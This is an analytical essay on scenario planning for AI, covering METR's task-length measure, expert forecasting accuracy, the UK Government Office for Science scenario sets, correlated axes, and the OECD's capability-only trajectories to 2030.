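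The whole middle path would not necessarily arrive in 2027 or 2028, because it describes systems that can do most of what a remote worker does, and METR's tasks cover a much narrower range of work. The office says it treated METR's data as one source among many and did not simply extend the trend. But task length is one of the few numbers in the office's capability descriptions, so it is one of the few parts a reader can check.

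### How much weight the measure can bear

An even chance of success is a low standard, and few managers would delegate three days of work at that success rate. METR gives the example of OpenAI's 2025 model GPT-5, which has a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Time horizons at an 80% success rate are shorter, although they grow at a similar pace. METR also bases task lengths on how long the work takes someone new to the project, such as a freelancer, and people who already know the work would usually finish sooner.

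Most of the tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity, and they come with clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the analysis to other areas, such as self-driving and general computer use, and found similar exponential trends but very different time horizons. METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. The recent acceleration may extend to fewer areas than the growth itself. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and cautioned that progress might not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check.

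METR's own November update showed how large the difference can be. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Yet METR's rating of models at designing tests rose from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier to "borderline above the bar" for the newest ones. This is a noticeable change within a year, and a workshop cycle can easily last longer.

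The author and investor Ramez Naam goes further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), which compares forecasts with data from OpenAI and Google on how their employees actually use AI. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that the time horizon on real work at 80% success was about 9 minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart were 41 and 33 times higher. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than such extrapolations implied. The size of the gap is uncertain because Naam derived the higher figures from a broader index of AI benchmarks, not from direct METR measurements. But if the gap is anywhere near that large, a health or employment department, whose concern is AI in ordinary work, has more time than METR's doubling rate suggests.

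METR also changed its tasks, which makes its figures hard to compare over time. The 12 hours of February 2026 and the 27 hours of November come from different sets of tasks, so it would be a mistake to infer from them a little over one doubling in nine months, which is close to the old rate. The tasks behind the original estimates mostly took people 8 hours or less, as METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains, so METR added longer ones. By May 2026 it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable even on the enlarged set, and in November it extended the tasks again. Faisal reports that most of the human times in the newest set are estimates. The people who measure AI evidently face the same problem as those who write scenarios about it, since METR had to change its tasks twice in about a year.

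The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. In a pseudonymous reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. Doubling times always changed by less than 10%, but the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would put METR's 27-hour estimate anywhere between about 12 and 62 hours. Because growth is so fast, an error of that size would shift the date at which AI reaches a horizon of one working month by only about four months at the new rate, or eight at the old one. The objection depends mainly on the growth rate, so these doubts weaken it less than they weaken any claim about what AI can do in a given month. It is strongest for software, and how far it applies to the rest of the economy is still open.

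### What lasts longer than a cycle

In 2026, the UK Government Office for Science said it had deliberately avoided tracking individual AI models because such details would soon be out of date. It concentrated on outcomes for 2030, such as which cognitive tasks people will still do better than AI and how AI's abilities will affect the real world. Shell's experience gives this approach some support. Its planners misjudged the timing of the oil disruption by two years but were right about the causes, so a scenario can get its dates wrong and still help people prepare.

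The questions have lasted best, and all five headings on the 2023 list still mattered in 2026. The developments that the office treated as nearly certain in 2023 have largely held too. The leading models kept improving, and a small number of companies stayed at the front, although some of those are now Chinese. But questions this broad last easily. "How rapidly will AI improve beyond today's capabilities?" can never go out of date, because "today" always means the time of reading. The question gives an official a sound agenda but doesn't help them decide how much change to plan for by a given year.

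The scales have become outdated fastest. The low end of the 2023 capability scale was obsolete within about two years of the report's publication date, and events had begun to overtake the low end of the 2026 scale within five months. This is the most serious problem that the pace of AI has caused for the method, because the ends of the scales are supposed to mark the limits of what is plausible. It is also the easiest to fix, because a small team could compare the ends of each scale with new evidence every few months and put a date on every score without new workshops.

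How well the stories last depends on what drives them. The spiral of job losses and weak spending in Transformation Economy would work much the same way whether the AI arrived in 2027 or 2030. Rivalry between the US and China and pressure to neglect safety drive Take-Off, and a faster timetable would strengthen both.

Slow Burn is more fragile because it ties its slowdown after 2028 to a particular level of ability. Suppose time horizons keep doubling, even at the old seven-month rate, until the end of 2028 and then level off. AI would by then handle software tasks longer than a month, which the office associates with its middle path, but further progress would be as slow as on its slowest path. None of the five stories describes that combination. A department that used Slow Burn as its cautious case in 2029 could be testing its plans against software abilities that AI had passed years earlier.

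## Can a workshop get the technical expertise it needs?

Setting the ends of each scale takes a good idea of what AI can do now and how far it could get by the target year. Intuitive logics does not supply that knowledge. Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, reviewed techniques that AI developers could borrow from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They recommended scenario analysis but pointed out that it gives no guidance on how to choose or combine driving forces, so the result depends largely on what the participants know. One of their illustrations, a grid that crosses the supply of natural gas with the government's approach to the energy industry, is almost the same as the one Wack tried in France and found inadequate.

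Participants have to rank forces by importance and uncertainty from their own knowledge. A group that thinks the supply of computing power is predictable will write different scenarios from a group that thinks it is highly uncertain, and no later step shows which group was right. Someone also has to judge which combinations of outcomes are inconsistent before striking them out. This reliance on participants' knowledge was tolerable for Shell because its own exploration staff knew the odds of finding oil.

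### Who knows the frontier

Few people know firsthand what the most advanced AI systems can do, and most of them work for the few companies that build those systems. Much of what they know is confidential. In autumn 2026, the AI developer Anthropic gave METR extensive access to internal data so METR could judge how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the supporting evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster.

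Access to private evidence did not resolve every question either. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators also read a private version of Anthropic's August risk report. They agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed an early-warning threshold. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain. A workshop participant with only the public report would have had little basis for choosing between the two assessments.

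*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) is a RAND review that language models mostly drafted and RAND researchers directed and checked. It calls the automation of AI research the most relevant leading indicator of rapid gains in capability. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues think the leading developers are best placed to track this automation but may be reluctant to share the results. They expect outsiders who try to infer it from indirect signals to be much less reliable.

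Still, the redactions hid METR's evidence more than its conclusions, and a team setting the ends of an axis mostly needs the conclusions. A government can also get closer to frontier AI than a think tank can. In 2026, the UK office could work with the government's own testers at the AI Security Institute.

A harder problem is that expert knowledge goes out of date within months. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) of the AI Futures Project, which specialises in forecasting AI progress, revised a forecast they had published three months before. Kokotajlo's median date moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 for one milestone, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

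In November the group had to revise again. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI itself had sped up progress 1.7-fold. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the probability of an acceleration that large by November below 4%. If full-time forecasters can be this far off after one quarter, an expert who briefs a workshop in January may need to correct the briefing before the participants publish in June.

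### Where a group without specialists goes wrong

A group that follows AI only through the news will probably list investment, chips, regulation and public opinion among its driving forces, but it is more likely to miss technical ones. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, names four drivers of recent progress: training on very large amounts of data, reinforcement learning (rewarding a model for good answers), giving a model more computing power while it works on a problem, and building software that lets it act as an agent. Such drivers can have large effects within weeks. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the best score on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard maths problems, rose from 2% to 24% with OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons at length before answering. A group whose only technical driver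 was "bigger models" would have had no reason to expect this jump.

Participants without technical expertise may overestimate or underestimate how uncertain a factor is when they rank it. Sarma and colleagues regard trends in computing power and the relationship between model scale and performance as relatively good predictive signals, but a newcomer might think both are unpredictable. A newcomer may also take as settled something that specialists dispute. Sarma and colleagues report that people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about how soon advanced AI will arrive and how dangerous it will be. The 6G group treated disagreement among participants as a sign of uncertainty, which works only if the participants know enough to disagree. Otherwise they may all share a wrong assumption and put it in the background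 of every story.

People setting extremes tend to start from today's systems and add a little. Experienced people can make this mistake too. Todd, who writes about AI for a living, admits to having made it with test scores. A rise from 2% to 4% is a doubling, so if progress is exponential, an equal step from 10% leads to 20%, not 12%. The UK office had help from more than 70 experts in 2023, but the low end of its capability scale still went out of date years early.

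### How well experts have forecast AI

The best early test of whether specialists would do better is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants made forecasts and tried to persuade each other. Some were specialists in AI, climate, nuclear weapons or pandemics, and others were superforecasters, people with an excellent record in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitics. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored the 38 of 172 questions that had known answers by mid-2025.

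Four of the outcomes concerned AI benchmarks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what actually happened:

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition maths) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
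| Its score on QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The four results are not really independent, because the unexpectedly rapid improvement of language models was behind all of them. The experts' greater accuracy may also not come from technical insight, since specialists may simply expect more of their own field. On climate technology, the experts were again more optimistic than the superforecasters, and there it made them less accurate. Clean hydrogen cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, against median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts.

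The two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. Both did far better than a sample of the educated public, whose accuracy was roughly that of the 3rd percentile among tournament participants, so some skill or knowledge helps. But individual forecasters did not beat a simple extrapolation of the current trend, partly because many questions were about slow-moving quantities, which suit extrapolation.

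Combining the forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but even the combined forecasts did not outperform trend extrapolation. Simply inviting more experts may not help. Suppose every expert's forecast contains the same error b, plus a personal error that varies independently with standard deviation s. The expected squared error of the average of n forecasts is then b² + s²/n, so adding experts shrinks only the second term. If b and s are equal, going from 5 experts to 50 reduces the total from 1.2b² to 1.02b², or by 15%.

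The Forecasting Research Institute has since set up a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public, who give numerical forecasts about AI in monthly surveys (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). The experts include economists and policy researchers as well as AI scientists, so the panel is a less direct test of technical knowledge than its name suggests.

The same pattern appeared on the panel's coding question in late 2025. The median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14% of the problems on a hard programming benchmark in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, five years ahead of the forecast. A reader pointed out below the post that the relevant set had only 15 problems, so 33% means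 five correct answers.

In the panel's eighth wave, in April and May 2026, participants predicted how long METR's time horizon at 80% success would be by the end of the year. It stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. While the survey was still open, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which had an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

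The experts' forecast implies that the horizon doubles about every seven months, the average rate since 2019. At the faster rate that METR reported in November, the horizon would be over seven hours by the end of the year. Todd forecast six hours, but had earlier expected slower progress, partly because it was unclear in early 2025 whether the faster trend since 2024 would last. The experts were even more cautious about the longer term. Their median date for an 80% horizon of eight hours was 2030, although even seven-month doublings would reach it in the autumn of 2027. Superforecasters said 2028 and the public 2037. So expertise hardly affected the forecast for the next eight months, and on the longer question the superforecasters expected faster progress than the experts, although they had been the more conservative group in 2022.

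A December 2024 survey, which Todd discusses, suggests that a narrower panel of working AI researchers would not have done better. In it, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at the top AI conferences estimated when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Their median answer was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. The panel's experts had been less sceptical than the surveyed researchers. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that they gave a median probability of 60% that AI would solve, or help solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040.

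Heads of AI companies erred slightly the other way. Todd estimates that developments they predicted in six months usually took six to eighteen months. They see unreleased systems, which presumably helps, but they also have a commercial reason to sound confident. Their record supports listening to people inside the companies and allowing for some delay.

A group of 421 people forecast AI capabilities in 2025 fairly accurately, according to an analysis by Epoch AI. Most were recruited through a newsletter and social media. Nearly three-quarters had some professional or academic experience of AI, usually five years or less, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Their median forecast for the FrontierMath benchmark was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Their forecasts were also close on a set of machine-learning research tasks, slightly too high on a software benchmark,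 and too low on computer use and cybersecurity. Because the respondents were relatively inexperienced, close attention to recent trends may matter more than seniority. But they chose to take part, they were forecasting only a year ahead, and some knew the o3 results when they answered.

### Setting the scale and tracing the consequences

Practitioners in Shell's tradition would say that scenarios are meant to change the assumptions of the people who will use them, which this evidence doesn't test. On this view, those people have to take part in the workshop, whether or not they understand reinforcement learning. Outsiders can also widen the range of ideas. Sarma and colleagues similarly recommend that forecasting efforts bring in econometricians, cognitive scientists, historians of technology and researchers on complex systems to expose blind spots. They also want forecasting institutions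 to be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict, which is a reason not to fill a workshop with AI company staff.

Organisers can also bring in technical knowledge before or after the workshop. Jaworski did this through interviews at Shell, although those were with executives about their concerns. The Ottawa workshop had a background paper, and participants could comment on a draft of the report afterwards. Cass-Beggs and da Mota had already settled the capability trajectories in the background paper. They thought a complete stall unlikely but included it because it marked one limit of the range. With the trajectories settled, a security official with no background in machine learning could contribute fully to a discussion of what a stall, or a superintelligence, would mean for intelligence work.

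This division of labour makes sense because the two tasks need different knowledge. To set the capability scale, a team must know which trends are reliable, what is holding progress back and what developers are about to release. Tracing the consequences requires knowing how hospitals buy software or how a ministry behaves in a crisis, and AI specialists have no special advantage there. The forecasters in Epoch AI's analysis, who were so accurate on FrontierMath, expected three leading AI companies to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did. An earlier Open Philanthropy analysis of forecasts on the prediction site Metaculus found that forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth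 in computing power and research output and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators.

The practitioners' reply is therefore convincing about consequences but much weaker about the scale. If the organisers set the top of the scale too low, officials won't produce a story about what lies above it, however good their discussion is. Expert review at the end of a project can catch this, but by then the group has built its stories around the axes and will be reluctant to replace them. The technical briefing is more useful before the group chooses its axes, with a short update before publication.

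Some consequences also depend on technical detail, so the two groups can't work entirely apart. OpenAI rates the risk that its models could help create chemical, biological or nuclear threats. Epoch AI's forecasters gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise this rating from medium to high in 2025, but it did. Many respondents had argued, probably correctly, that models would not invent new threats, but they overlooked how much a model could help someone with basic training. Epoch AI mentions another study in which biology experts and superforecasters badly underestimated the same effect. Neither AI knowledge nor biological knowledge was enough alone, so a workshop on such risks needs both kinds of specialist working together.

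A few well-briefed specialists are probably enough for the scale itself, provided the organisers don't ask them for a consensus. Koessler and Schuett suggest adding expert forecasts or statistical methods when an issue is especially complex or important, and the capability axis is both. Such forecasts are useful for their spread. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected 33% on the programming benchmark by 2030, while a quarter of the superforecasters expected at least 60%. A scenario team can build a story on the higher figure without deciding which forecast is right.

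A workshop should also be slow to discard outcomes that specialists consider improbable. If a team had excluded every outcome with a probability below 5%, it would have kept an Olympiad gold medal by 2025 under the domain experts' forecast of 8.6%, but excluded it under the superforecasters' 2.3%. The team would also have excluded the acceleration that Lifland and colleagues inferred from METR's report, less than three months before they concluded that it was already happening.

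## Can capability progress be treated as one uncertainty among several?

A well-briefed group can set a good capability scale and still go wrong when combining it with other scales. The grid treats its axes as independent, so any outcome on one can be paired with any outcome on the others. This is awkward for AI because capability affects how widely people use it, how many jobs it replaces, who can afford to build it and how safe it is. If capability largely determines these other outcomes, the scenarios vary less than their number suggests.

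### Why axes should vary separately

Suppose a group picks two uncertainties, such as whether AI becomes highly capable and whether businesses adopt it widely, and thinks each is equally likely to go either way. Crossing them gives a grid with four corners, each with a probability of 25% if the two are unrelated. More generally, the probabilities depend on the correlation, r, which runs from −1 (always opposite) through 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always the same). Each matched corner, where both are high or both are low, has a probability of (1 + r)/4, and each mixed corner has a probability of (1 − r)/4.

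With a correlation of 0.7, each matched corner has a probability of 42.5% and each mixed corner 7.5%. The two matched stories therefore account for 85% of the probability, but all four stories get equal page space and workshop time. Because intuitive logics normally assigns no probabilities, readers can't see the imbalance. A department might report that its plan copes with three of the four futures. The plan would have a 92.5% chance of coping if it fails in a mixed corner, but only a 57.5% chance if it fails in a matched one.

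A scenario for a mixed quadrant can still be worth writing. A 7.5% chance that businesses largely ignore highly capable AI is too big to dismiss, and forecasters have given lower probabilities to AI results that then happened. But the writers need a specific reason why the two uncertainties would diverge, or they are including the scenario only to fill a quadrant.

The grids for business have this problem to different degrees. The World Economic Forum's axes are AI advancement and workforce readiness. Training programmes don't determine what AI developers build, but the same training leaves workers less ready if AI advances faster. O'Reilly's axes, AI's ability to replace human work and the speed at which employers adopt it, are more directly linked, because employers have more reason to adopt AI that can do the job.

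Morphological analysis handles such links better than the grid, but it can only keep or exclude each pair of outcomes. It keeps unlikely pairs and gives them the same weight as any others.

### Capability in the two UK sets

The Government Office for Science states in the glossary of its 2026 edition that the axes should "be independent of each other". In an annex to the same edition, it explains how each uncertainty affects the others, and it links capability to all five.

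The office expects that as AI becomes more capable, people will use it more and it will displace more workers. It also expects access to narrow, because only the largest companies can supply the data and computing power that the best systems need. Security would probably fall because safety measures tend to lag behind new abilities, and cooperation would probably fall as countries race each other. The office qualifies several of these links, noting for example that slower progress wouldn't guarantee that open models catch up, and that powerful AI could also push countries to cooperate. But it sorts its five scenarios by capability path and uses the other uncertainties to distinguish scenarios on the same path, so in practice it doesn't treat capability as just one of six axes.

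The scores allow a rough check on how closely the other uncertainties follow capability. The Government Office for Science scored its 2023 scenarios from 1 to 5 on five uncertainties, and in 2026 it used six. The table uses the 2026 names for both sets.

| Scenario | Capability | Adoption | Job displacement | Distribution and access | Security | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **2023** | | | | | | |
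| Unpredictable Advanced AI | 5 | 2 | – | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | 4 | 3 | – | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| AI 'Wild West' | 3 | 3 | – | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | 5 | 5 | – | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| AI Disappoints | 1 | 2 | – | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| **2026** | | | | | | |
| Slow Burn | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
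| Transformation Economy | 3 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Correlating the capability column with each of the others gives these results:

| Correlation of capability with | 2023 set | 2026 set | Direction the office expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption | 0.49 | 0.67 | Positive |
| Job displacement | – | 0.76 | Positive |
| Distribution and access | 0.22 | −0.64 | Negative |
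| Security | −0.24 | −0.33 | Negative |
| Cooperation | −0.79 | −0.29 | Negative |

In the 2026 set, all five correlations have the sign the office expects. The strongest is with job displacement, which the office split off from adoption that year. Displacement also correlates with adoption at 0.73, so the new axis adds less variety than a sixth axis could. This supports the Centre for Future Generations' decision not to give job losses their own axis.

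These figures reflect the authors' choices, not estimates of how the uncertainties move in the real world. The office and its experts chose the 2023 scenarios partly for their diversity, and most of the 2026 scenarios were developed from them. People who want contrasting scenarios look for unusual combinations, so the scores could easily understate the real links between the uncertainties.

With only five scenarios in each set, a single scenario can also change the result. Without Augmented Growth, the 2026 correlation between capability and cooperation would be −0.82, close to the 2023 figure, instead of −0.29. Without Take-Off, the correlation with displacement would fall from 0.76 to 0.45. The office also gives Slow Burn inconsistent access scores, 3 in the scenario itself and 2 in the annex, and using the 2 weakens the correlation with distribution from −0.64 to −0.47.

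Some of the pattern arises because the stories are pleasant or grim overall. The office expects secure AI to displace more workers, because organisations will trust it to work with less supervision. This implies a positive correlation between security and displacement, but the correlation in the 2026 scores is −0.67. The main reason is that Augmented Growth is pleasant in most respects, so it has secure systems and few job losses, while Take-Off is grim in most respects, so it has insecure systems and many job losses. Only Transformation Economy, with fairly secure AI and heavy job losses, clearly follows the office's reasoning.

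The 2023 scenarios varied more at the top of the capability scale. Unpredictable Advanced AI and Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge both scored 5 for capability, but the first scored 5 for access, 1 for safety and 2 for use, while the second scored 1 for access, 4 for safety and 5 for use. When the office merged the two in 2026, it lost its only example of very capable AI that few people use. The office acknowledges that its scenarios generally assume higher capability leads to higher adoption, and that this assumption could fail if access is heavily restricted or if legal, organisational and cultural barriers persist. Every 2026 scenario that scores 3 or more for capability scores at least 4 for adoption, so none of them covers that possibility.

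### What capability leaves open

The scenarios Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy provide the best reply to the objection. Both score 3 for capability, and the office describes their AI in almost identical words. But displacement scores 2 in one and 4 in the other, and cooperation scores 5 in one and 1 in the other. An official who knew only how capable AI would be in 2030 couldn't tell which of these scenarios to prepare for.

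The slower path also has a pair of scenarios, Slow Burn and Open Frontier, with the same level of AI capability. In Slow Burn, AI spreads at about the pace of electrification in the early twentieth century because public opposition and doubts about legal liability hold businesses back. In Open Frontier, it spreads at about the pace of the internet. Businesses can adapt cheap open models to their own needs, and they give these models more freedom to act. As a result, Open Frontier has a higher displacement score than Augmented Growth, even though AI is much more capable in Augmented Growth.

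Research on how people respond to AI gives these stories some support. In one study cited by the Government Office for Science, 90% of people preferred advice they believed came from a human expert, even when they rated the AI's advice as better. Another found that people would accept self-driving cars only if they were considerably safer than human drivers. The share of UK firms using AI has also grown far more slowly than the length of task that AI can complete. Adoption may well follow capability after a delay that depends on people and institutions.

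Other factors can also affect capability. In the Open Frontier scenario, conflict over chip supplies slows AI progress, whereas the office expects rivalry to accompany faster progress in its annex. Both are plausible, since a race encourages investment and a war over chip factories could stop it. If the two effects partly cancel out, cooperation may be less closely tied to capability than job displacement is, and so make a better second axis.

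Virmajoki and Laakkonen (2024), in *Scenarios of AI and Scenarios of the Society*, make a general case for separating a technology from its surroundings, because its effects depend on the society it enters and on when it arrives. They illustrate this with the atomic bomb. The physicist Leo Szilard patented the idea of a nuclear chain reaction in 1934, but scientists discovered fission only in December 1938, and the first bomb exploded in July 1945. Virmajoki and Laakkonen ask what would have happened if several countries had built the bomb in the early 1930s, amid a depression and the rise of dictatorships. The same technology would have led to a very different century, whether governments used it in regional wars or were deterred by it from fighting.

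They therefore propose writing two sets of scenarios, one about AI and one about the context in which people will use it, and then "injecting" each AI scenario into each context. Their worked example, about universities, combines AI that finds links between research fields with a push for researchers to work across disciplines. An advanced tool has little effect if universities keep their disciplines apart, but if they encourage joint work, it speeds that work up and may help create new fields. The two axes are close to independent in this case, because university funding rules have little influence on how good the AI becomes.

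AI and its context are harder to separate on a national scale. Nuclear weapons did much to shape the Cold War, so a scenario of the 1950s without them would have been a poor context in which to introduce them. Virmajoki and Laakkonen accept that technology and society shape each other, and their own timetable shows how hard the two are to separate. It pairs incremental AI with small policy adjustments over the first five years, possible breakthroughs with shifting social norms over the next ten, and transformative AI with fundamental social change after that, so AI and society change together, as they do along the diagonal of a correlated grid. Their case for considering context is convincing but conceptual, and they haven't tested whether separate scenario sets lead to better plans.

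### The opposite objection: too many uncertainties

Some critics think AI involves too many interacting uncertainties for scenario planning. Stefan Michel, a professor at the Swiss business school IMD, argued in *Why the future of AI marks the end of scenario planning* (2023) that the method works best with a single critical uncertainty, such as the price of oil. Michel listed 24 technologies that interact with AI, from quantum computing to wearable devices, asked ChatGPT how many ways they could combine, and got 16,777,239. Since nobody can follow that many interactions, Michel recommends that companies give up scenario planning and learn by experimenting with AI.

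ChatGPT's answer is slightly wrong. A set of 24 items has 2²⁴ = 16,777,216 subsets. One of these is empty and 24 contain a single technology, which leaves 16,777,191 groups of two or more that could interact. ChatGPT's answer equals 2²⁴ − 1 + 24, so it may have added the 24 instead of subtracting it. This error hardly affects the argument. The size of the groups matters more, because nearly all of them contain many technologies. Only 276 are pairs, which a diligent team could check in a few days.

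If a count of this kind ruled out scenarios for AI, it would rule them out for almost everything. The group that studied the business of 6G networks started with 146 driving forces, which have 2¹⁴⁶ (about 9 × 10⁴³) subsets, and still produced twelve scenarios. Any list of 24 things that affect oil would have given Shell's planners millions of subsets. IMD presents the oil price as one unknown that depends on a set of other developments, so even the single uncertainty in Michel's example combines many smaller ones.

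In the clustering step of intuitive logics, workshop participants combine related trends. Michel's list needs this step because many of its entries overlap. Deep learning, advanced machine learning algorithms and natural language processing are hardly separate trends. Advanced semiconductors, energy-efficient computing, brain-inspired chips and cloud computing all affect how much computing power AI developers can get, so a workshop could treat them as one uncertainty. Participants would probably drop other entries, such as blockchain and smart cities, when they ranked the list by importance.

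Clustering hides whatever happens inside a cluster. Michel is right that interacting technologies can produce results that nobody would foresee by extending current trends. A group that merges four kinds of hardware into "computing power" won't notice if one of them makes the others obsolete. But scenarios don't have to cover every interaction to be useful. Michel also wants each scenario to be likely, which intuitive logics does not require.

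Convergence Analysis, an AI governance research group, estimates that simply thinking through every combination works for at most about four to six variables, depending on how many values each can take. It reports that Hua and Belfield, who studied whether the EU could enforce its competition law as AI develops, faced 486 combinations and mostly examined one variable at a time instead.

Considering each uncertainty separately saves work but misses effects that appear only in combination. Convergence Analysis gives the example of how soon AGI arrives and how hard it is to make safe. Taken separately, a later date and an easier safety problem might both seem preferable. But if safety turns out to be easy, an earlier date could be better because people would get the benefits sooner.

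A team led by Kilian worked with 14 variables that had 47 possible values between them, which allows 15,116,544 combinations. The team asked experts for forecasts on each variable and used computer-based morphological analysis to find four scenarios that captured the main clusters of opinion. According to Convergence Analysis, this was possible because the team didn't treat the variables as independent. When some values make others implausible, most combinations can be ruled out.

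The two objections are in tension. If AI's uncertainties depend strongly on one another, far fewer combinations are plausible than Michel's count suggests. If they are largely independent, more combinations are plausible, but a grid of two or three uncertainties works as intended. Dependence causes problems for a grid but helps morphological analysis, provided the team gets the links right. Kilian's team took the links from expert forecasts, and AI experts have often made the same mistakes.

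### Varying capability alone

Michel's preference for a single critical uncertainty suggests another answer, which is to write scenarios about capability alone. Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) did this for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*. They used expert interviews, a research review and trend extrapolation to write four scenarios, in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates.

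They made the scenarios concrete by estimating how long a software task AI could complete half the time by the middle of 2030:

| Scenario | Assumption about task length | Software tasks by mid-2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Progress Stalls | Reaches double the 2025 level, then levels off | 4 hours |
| Progress Slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer than the last | 2 days |
| Progress Continues | Doubles at the current rate | 24 days |
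| Progress Accelerates | Each doubling is 10% faster than the last | More than a month |

The lowest of these paths, in which progress stalls, was out of date almost at once. The scenarios use evidence up to October 2025, and the OECD published them in February 2026. That month, METR's best estimate of the length of software tasks AI could complete was about 12 hours, three times what the stalled path allows for 2030.

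Hobbs and colleagues also score AI on nine abilities, including language, creativity, memory and handling physical objects, with 5 meaning roughly human level. Investment, public opinion and government policy are not scored and appear only as possible reasons for faster or slower progress. The scenarios contain no separate outcomes for jobs, ownership or international relations, so only capability varies.

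Even the nine abilities mostly rise together. The four main scenarios assume that the abilities keep improving at their current speeds relative to one another, so in effect they lie along a single line from weak AI to strong AI. Hobbs and colleagues add eight variants, most of which let some abilities move ahead of others or fall behind. In Forgetful AI, for instance, progress continues but memory lags. This also forces down the scores for social skills, because an AI system has to remember people to deal with them well, and for problem solving, because it can't retain what it learns along the way. The abilities therefore depend on one another in the same way that capability is linked to jobs and security.

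This approach makes no claim about adoption or job losses, so it doesn't treat them as independent of capability. Hobbs and colleagues do warn, in both of their faster scenarios, that rapid technical progress could coincide with slower adoption and declining public acceptance. Conversely, a technical stall could coincide with high investment and broad acceptance. In one of their historical comparisons, which fits the second case well, passenger aircraft stopped getting faster around 1960, at about 500 knots, but the number of people who flew kept growing for decades.

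The drawback is that a department can't learn much about its own field from capability scenarios. A health ministry that knows AI can do a month-long software project still has to work out whether hospitals will buy it, whether patients will trust it and which company will own the records. The OECD offers its scenarios as a baseline for that kind of work.

### Capability as the first branch

The 2026 UK scenarios come close to doing this. Their three capability paths closely resemble the OECD's upper three, and Hamish Hobbs, who drafted the OECD paper, is on the UK office's list of outside experts. The office adds two contrasting stories to its slow path, two to its middle path and one to its fast path. The scenarios therefore branch first on capability and then on other uncertainties.

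A tree doesn't require independent axes. The group chooses a level of capability and asks which questions are still open at that level, so the questions can differ between paths. If AI can do only part of most jobs, the main question may be whether businesses adopt it. If AI can do most of a remote worker's job, adoption is easier to assume, and the question becomes whether AI assists people or replaces them. Each scenario must still explain why its events happen, but the group doesn't have to invent one just to fill an empty quadrant.

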